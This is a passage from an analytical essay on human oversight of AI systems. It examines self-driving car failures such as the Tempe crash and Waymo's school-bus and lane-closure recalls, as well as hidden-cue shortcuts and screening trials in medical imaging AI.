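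Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The main high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring or border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The two articles don't apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to the EU's vehicle approval rules. The Commission has to take the same requirements into account when it writes new rules about AI in vehicles.

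## Perception failures in automated driving

Driverless cars have built up the kind of measured safety record that reliabilists ask for, but they have also failed in ways that seem bizarre to people who drive. Their software works in stages. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a list of objects, each with a position and a category. Prediction estimates where each object will go, and planning chooses the car's path and speed. A car that drives past a stopped school bus may have missed the flashing lights, which is a perception error, or it may have detected them and planned badly.

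### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car controlled by Uber's software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car first detected the woman from about 350 feet away but never classified her as a pedestrian.

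| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
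| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software mispredicted the pedestrian's path because its predictions depended on her category in two ways. It combined an object's earlier positions with a goal typical of its category, and it discarded those positions whenever the category changed. After each change it therefore had no record of her movement and treated her as stationary. When a category lasted long enough for a new record to build up, the software gave her the goal of travelling along the lane, as it would for a vehicle or bicycle there. Even if it had labelled her correctly, it would not have given her the goal of crossing, because it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks. It could have used her speed to predict that she would cross, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

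Much of the perception error's effect came from a rule in the prediction stage that discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its category changed. The sensors had located the pedestrian for more than five seconds, and her successive positions led towards the car's lane. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep those positions when the category changes, and to allow for people crossing midblock. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision, though the engineers already knew what had gone wrong when they made the changes.

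Planning made things worse by holding back braking for one second after the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had introduced this delay to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. By then the braking the software was allowed to use could not prevent the collision, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors, and its system avoided the collision in 17.

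The operator could have known that people crossed the road midblock, because operators met them on the job and practiced for such encounters in Uber's training. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. She was much less likely to know that the software lost track of a person whenever it changed that person's label. The tablet beside her displayed the route and the car's movement, and the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

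The driver didn't need to know any of this to prevent the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and respond. But even an attentive driver could not have waited for the car to react. By the NTSB's figures, the last moment to brake to a stop was about two seconds before impact, and the software recognised the danger 0.8 seconds later.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The crash shows what Uber's design required of the operator, but because she was distracted, it doesn't test whether people can foresee a perception failure.

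### Errors after correct perception

The clearest recent documents concern Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Every US state requires traffic to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars stopped for such buses and then drove on while the signals were still active. Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles and reported the recall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

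According to the filing, a software feature kept the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. An update released in August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards it sometimes calculated that the waiting car was blocking the bus and should move. Perception had mostly worked, since the cars had stopped or were stopping. As in the update experiments by Bansal and colleagues, a new version failed in a situation the old one had handled reliably.

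Not every school-bus case fits this account. In the incident that prompted the first investigation, Waymo said its car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign were not visible, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*. That would make the failure a limit of perception.

Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin school district had counted a 20th violation by 1 December. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents under review came after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

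In one of the later incidents, a human check failed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a Waymo car in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. The software flagged the right uncertainty by sending a remote employee the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee answered "No", although the red lights were flashing and the stop arms were out, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

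Two other recalls concern what the software did with correct information. In one, a May filing (NHTSA, 2026) records that on faster roads a Waymo car might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. The other followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. According to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a second-hand summary of the filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, the car correctly stopped at the officer's signal. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer. As in Tempe, the software did not keep the information it had, and the car moved off when the junction looked clear.

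### Cones and closed lanes

Automated cars have failed to recognise closures in freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles and 13 events. In Phoenix, cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them, five times on a single day. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes on one day in May. All the cars ran the same software, so the same mistake recurred across the fleet, whereas a human driver's mistake would usually be limited to one car.

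The filing attributes the Bay Area events to the software giving too much priority to other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. The field for describing the cause is blank. An outside auditor therefore can't tell whether perception or planning was mainly at fault, or which cue the software missed.

The repair addressed both by improving recognition, giving construction zones more weight against other hazards, and slowing the car if it might be in one. All the cars had it by 29 June. Between 1 October and 9 November, Waymo recorded 11 more entries into closed lanes, according to Tiền Phong, including three after it had tightened its restrictions. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that California then barred Waymo's cars from freeways, and that the company stopped driving on them across the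 US and filed a new recall. Nobody was hurt. The new entries fit the last step of the argument about oversight, in which a failure comes back after a repair, though the public documents don't show that an odd cue was responsible.

### The measured record

Waymo's crash record is nevertheless much better than human drivers'. The peer-reviewed studies come mainly from Waymo's own researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the comparison of insurance claims. The table combines summaries in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

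| Miles without a driver | What the researchers counted | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% fewer |
| 7.1 million | Crashes reported to police | 55% fewer |
| 25.3 million | Property-damage claims | 88% fewer |
| 25.3 million | Bodily-injury claims | 92% fewer |

The reductions in claims were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to recent cars with modern driver assistance. A 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues extended the crash comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle crashes with injuries also fell significantly. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types across companies, and its results are consistent with both findings, although it can't measure crash rates because it doesn't use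 mileage.

Company researchers had a stake in these results, and their human benchmarks depend on corrections for road type and unreported crashes. But reductions this large, in both police and insurance data, are hard to explain by those choices alone.

The record is much weaker for deaths. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to prove its safety. By the 3/n bound, it would need about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than the human rate they used, 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

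Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on its death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, above the human range of 1.1 to 1.4 that *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives. Police-reported crashes are far more common, so fewer miles are enough for a comparison. At the same source's national average of 2.1 per million miles, human drivers would have about 119 over 56.7 million miles.

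These calculations also treat all the miles as evidence about one system. Waymo was driving about 2 million miles a week in summer 2025, according to School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing*. At that pace, the software with the school-bus fault drove roughly 14 million miles between its wide release in mid-September and the start of the repair. The millions of miles driven before that release could not have revealed the fault.

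### Safer on average and still surprising

The school-bus fault led to 12 known citations and no collisions, so it did not affect the crash rate. A more dangerous fault could also go unnoticed in the overall rate. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, including two at lane closures, and a driverless fleet has 20 over the same distance, including eight at lane closures. The fleet would have 80% fewer injury crashes overall but four times as many at lane closures, where road workers are at risk.

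An automated driving system's strengths and weaknesses can differ from a person's. In January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car hit the child at low speed. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that the car slowed from 17 to under 6 miles per hour, and its claim that an attentive human would have hit the child harder. Federal investigators were still examining the case in November. If Waymo is right, the software did well in a situation that people find hard, while other cars in the fleet drove past cones that people see easily.

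People on the road expect cars to behave as human drivers would. When a driver stops for a school bus, a student can reasonably assume that the driver has noticed the signals and will wait. In one of the Austin violations, a Waymo car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Human drivers pass school buses too, and Waymo reviewed how often they do so before deciding on its recall, but the filing doesn't give the figures. Even if Waymo's cars did so less often, a car that stopped first would have given the student less warning than one that never stopped.

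### Drivers who have to supervise

Many cars on sale can steer and control their speed but need the driver to watch the road constantly. The driver's mental model of the system matters more in these cars because the driver is the main safeguard when the system fails. The NTSB found driver inattention and overreliance on automation among the probable causes of crashes involving such cars in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018.

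The NTSB also noted in its Tempe report that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. Uber's fleet had travelled the route about 50,000 times. The operator looked down for 26.5 seconds on her first loop that night, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened, and nothing went wrong. Each uneventful trip gave her a reason to trust the software but was almost no evidence of how it would handle someone pushing a bicycle across the road.

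After Tempe, Uber put a second employee back in each test car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. The NTSB had already recommended that carmakers monitor drivers' engagement. Such monitoring would probably have helped in Tempe, where a person who looked up would have seen the danger. It would do less for a supervisor whose car had just stopped correctly for a school bus. The car might start again, and only a supervisor who knew about that fault would be ready to brake.

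## Hidden cues and clinical oversight in medical imaging

Clinicians who supervise an image classifier often cannot spot its errors by looking, as anyone watching the road can when a car enters a closed lane. The model may use something in a scan that no radiologist has learned to see, and the right answer may be known only after a biopsy, or when a tumour appears a year later.

### Race in X-rays

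Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to tell from a scan whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a network ranks a random member of a group above a random person outside it, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect network scores 1. The networks scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms. Those trained on chest X-rays did almost as well at hospitals that had supplied no training images. Radiologists generally believe that people can't tell a patient's race from these scans, though the study didn't test them on it.

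The researchers then looked for an ordinary explanation. For most candidates, they checked how well the suspected factor predicted race without the image.

| Information available to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| The whole chest X-ray | above 0.95 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.61 at most |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.65 at most |
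| Chest X-ray without its brightest parts, mainly bone | 0.94 to 0.96 |

The signal was also spread across the image. One ninth of the picture usually gave almost the same score, and covering the areas that heat maps marked as important still left an AUC of at least 0.67. When the researchers filtered out everything except the finest detail, the networks still worked on images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays. The score was clearly lower, at 0.75, for a network trained on a set with equal disease distribution. Patterns of disease may therefore carry part of the signal, or the balanced set may have given the network less to learn from.

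An inspector can't see the cue that models use to identify a patient's race from a scan, and a heat map doesn't show where it is. Moderate cropping or blurring doesn't remove it either, which rules out the common proposal to make models "colorblind". She can still compare a model's error rates between racial groups, as Gichoya and colleagues recommend, but only if hospitals record race and the groups are large enough. One of the chest X-ray collections has 1,935 Asian patients, and the researchers kept 30% of patients for testing. If a disease affects one patient in twenty, the test set would include about 29 Asian patients with it.

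Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to recognise race, so their study doesn't show that a network trained to find pneumonia uses race. They cite earlier evidence that chest X-ray models miss disease more often in Black and female patients, and infer that models appear to use what they can recognise. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

Later work has complicated the finding. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound at several institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalize well to new institutions. Their success with race seemed to come from known factors that differ between groups, so an auditor could probably name the cue in ultrasound. The X-ray result is harder to explain this way, because known factors reached a score of only 0.65 there.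 *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can also learn race or ethnicity without images, from vital signs alone.

### Hospital markers and surgical ink

In other cases investigators have identified the cue, usually because something had already made them suspicious. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a network with similar data. The 408 positive X-rays came from journal figures and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital, so any feature that revealed an X-ray's source also revealed its diagnosis.

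They found the shortcuts in four steps:

1. They tested the network on X-rays from Spanish hospitals, where it lost half of its predictive performance.
2. They made heat maps, which often marked the lungs but also the image borders and the letters that show which side of the body is which.
3. They trained a second kind of network to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and the reverse. It changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed the letters and altered the borders.
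4. They swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

Heat maps helped here, although Adebayo and colleagues found them unreliable for detecting shortcuts that researchers don't already suspect. The researchers knew from the failed test that something was wrong, and the letters appear on ordinary X-rays, so they didn't need to guess which images to inspect.

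Testing a model at another hospital does not reliably reveal whether it depends on hidden cues, however. The direction of the X-ray beam and the patient's position can both correlate with the diagnosis at several hospitals, and networks recognise them at new hospitals too. A model that uses them can pass an outside test without having learned much about the disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their network's performance came from signs of COVID-19.

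*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* has since tested the image collections themselves, using networks that each look for one suspected shortcut. The networks found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative cases in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. DeGrave and colleagues had found the same loss of performance with networks trained on Spanish X-rays, but they had combined positives from one archive with negatives from another. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites shortcut learning as a major reason no clinically viable COVID-19 model was produced in the pandemic's first year, and offers software that picks out suspicious training images for people to check.

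The ink study tested a cue that the researchers already suspected. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with a violet surgical pen before removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Julia Winkler and colleagues photographed 130 moles with and without these marks and gave the pictures to a melanoma classifier approved for sale in Europe. They then cropped the pictures to remove the ink. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

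| Pictures | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Benign moles called melanoma (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The classifier had probably learned from training pictures in which melanomas carried ink more often than benign moles. Ink raised the scores of benign moles and melanomas alike, which left their order mostly intact, so the AUC hardly changed. But the classifier calls a mole a melanoma when its score exceeds a fixed threshold, and ink pushed enough benign moles above it to triple the false alarms. An audit based on AUC alone would have missed this increase.

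The team next tested the scale bars that some cameras print on pictures. Four kinds of scale bar cut the share of benign moles that the classifier correctly cleared to between 0% and 43.9%, according to an abstract reproduced by Physician's Weekly. The researchers advise clinics to keep both ink and scale bars out of pictures meant for the classifier, a precaution that works only for cues clinicians can see and know about.

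### What radiologists ignore in a mammogram

Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, compared the cues that people and networks use without guessing what those cues were. They blurred mammograms to remove fine detail and recorded whose answers changed. Ten radiologists each read the same 720 examinations, with each examination shown at a setting chosen at random from nine, ranging from no blur to severe blur. Five networks of the same design read every examination at every setting.

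The effect of blurring depended on the type of lesion. For microcalcifications, which are tiny calcium deposits that appear as white specks, blurring made both radiologists and networks worse. For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, it made the networks worse but had almost no effect on the radiologists, so the networks were evidently using fine detail that the radiologists didn't need. This difference disappeared when the researchers pooled the two types, so a reader who saw only the pooled results could have concluded that radiologists and networks respond to blurring in the same way.

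Seven radiologists also outlined the most suspicious areas in 120 of the examinations. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside the outlines reduced the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image. Much of the detail the networks used was therefore outside the areas the radiologists found most suspicious. The study can't establish whether this detail reflects a real property of the breast or a trace of the equipment.

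Networks trained on blurred mammograms separated malignant soft tissue lesions from other cases about as well as networks trained on sharp ones. The fine detail was therefore unnecessary, unlike the fragile cues in Mouton and colleagues' image sets. But the reading set contained only about 30 malignant soft tissue lesions, so a modest drop in performance could have gone unnoticed. In practice, patients sometimes blur a mammogram by moving, and a radiologist who finds the blurred image easy to read would have no reason to expect the software to do worse.

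### Two large tests in screening

Such software can still be useful. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries don't have enough radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10 and one read the rest, with the software marking suspicious areas.

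Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. A higher detection rate could partly reflect harmless cancers, so the trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The top of that interval is below 1.20, the limit the researchers had set beforehand, so the trial shows that AI support is not much worse on this measure but leaves open whether it is better. Screening caught 80.5% of all cancers with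 AI and 73.8% without, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

The German PRAIM study was larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites, where radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the software. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and radiologists recalled about 4% of women in both groups. The research team included employees of Vara, the software's maker.

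PRAIM is especially informative about oversight because it recorded disagreements between radiologists and the software. The software tagged some examinations as normal before anyone read them. It also raised an alert if a radiologist cleared an examination that it had rated highly suspicious. The table shows the results for the group that used AI.

| Disagreement | Examinations | Women recalled | Cancers found |
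|---|---|---|---|
| A radiologist cleared the examination, then accepted the software's alert | 1,077 of 2,233 alerts | 541 | 204 |
| The software tagged the examination normal, but it still went to a panel of radiologists | 8,032 of 154,891 tagged | 1,905 | 20 |

The software caught about ten times as many cancers that people had missed as people caught that the software had missed. People made about 95 recalls for each cancer they found that the software had missed. The researchers estimated that if nobody had read the examinations the software tagged normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and the recall rate 15% lower.

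Those 20 cancers don't include any that both the software and the radiologists missed. The control group allows a rough check, because the software tagged those examinations too but didn't show the radiologists its tags. There, the radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations tagged normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. In the group where at least one radiologist used the software, the rate was 1.3 per 10,000. The tag may have led radiologists to overlook cancers they would otherwise have caught. They read the tagged examinations quickly, in a median of 16 seconds against 30 for those without a tag or an alert. But the difference in cancer rates rests on 45 cancers and is barely distinguishable from chance, and the radiologists chose which examinations to read with the software.

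### Following wrong advice

Laboratory experiments can test this more directly because the researchers decide when the advice is wrong. In the best-known one, published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
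|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures don't show how the radiologists would have performed without a suggestion, and neighbouring categories of suspicion are easy to confuse. Even so, experience only partly protected the radiologists against overreliance, and being aware of the risk, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for, may not be enough either.

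Radiologists can also give AI predictions too little weight. In another 2023 experiment, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that this was one reason the predictions did not improve radiologists' diagnoses on average. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own readings, although people and models share some errors.

When the radiologist sees the software's result may matter more than her general attitude. PRAIM's alert appeared only after the radiologist had reached a conclusion, so it couldn't influence her first reading, but the "normal" tag was there from the start. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, that went further and hid the software's results from both radiologists. Examinations that the software scored above a set level went to the panel even if neither radiologist had flagged them.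 Hiding the results keeps the readings independent but saves no reading time.

Radiologists who read the scan themselves can catch a model's distinctive errors without knowing which cue caused them. For example, a radiologist who sees a mass in a blurred mammogram can overrule a "normal" tag even if she doesn't know that the software depends on fine detail. The check fails if she looks less closely because of the tag. It also fails if the model reports a cancer that she can't see.

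### Monitoring after deployment

Errors that get past the radiologist may still show up in a hospital's records, some much sooner than others. If a clinic began photographing moles with ink on them, its melanoma classifier would flag three times as many benign ones, and staff could notice the rise within weeks, without any biopsy results. A cue that makes a model miss cancers gives no such signal, and the only evidence is a noisy count of interval cancers, which may be diagnosed up to two years later.

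Suppose a site screens 20,000 women a year, slightly fewer than a typical site in PRAIM. At the Swedish rate of 1.55 per 1,000, it would expect 31 interval cancers, but chance alone would often produce anything from 20 to 42. The software could therefore miss a third more of these cancers without the site's figures looking unusual. Many interval cancers are also not evidence of poor reading. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms from 119 such cases and found no sign of cancer in 82. Programmes can judge the software more reliably by pooling data across sites and reviewing the remaining cases one by one, which could also show whether the missed cancers came from one type of scanner or one group of patients.

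Updates need a separate check because they can move a model's errors to new cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a breast-screening model on old Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older version, which was the one tested in the Swedish MASAI trial. For interval cancers, the shares were 44.5% and 45.0%. The two versions may have given that score to nearly the same interval cancers or to partly different ones. Before switching, a hospital with archived mammograms and known outcomes can find out by listing the cancers on which the versions disagree.
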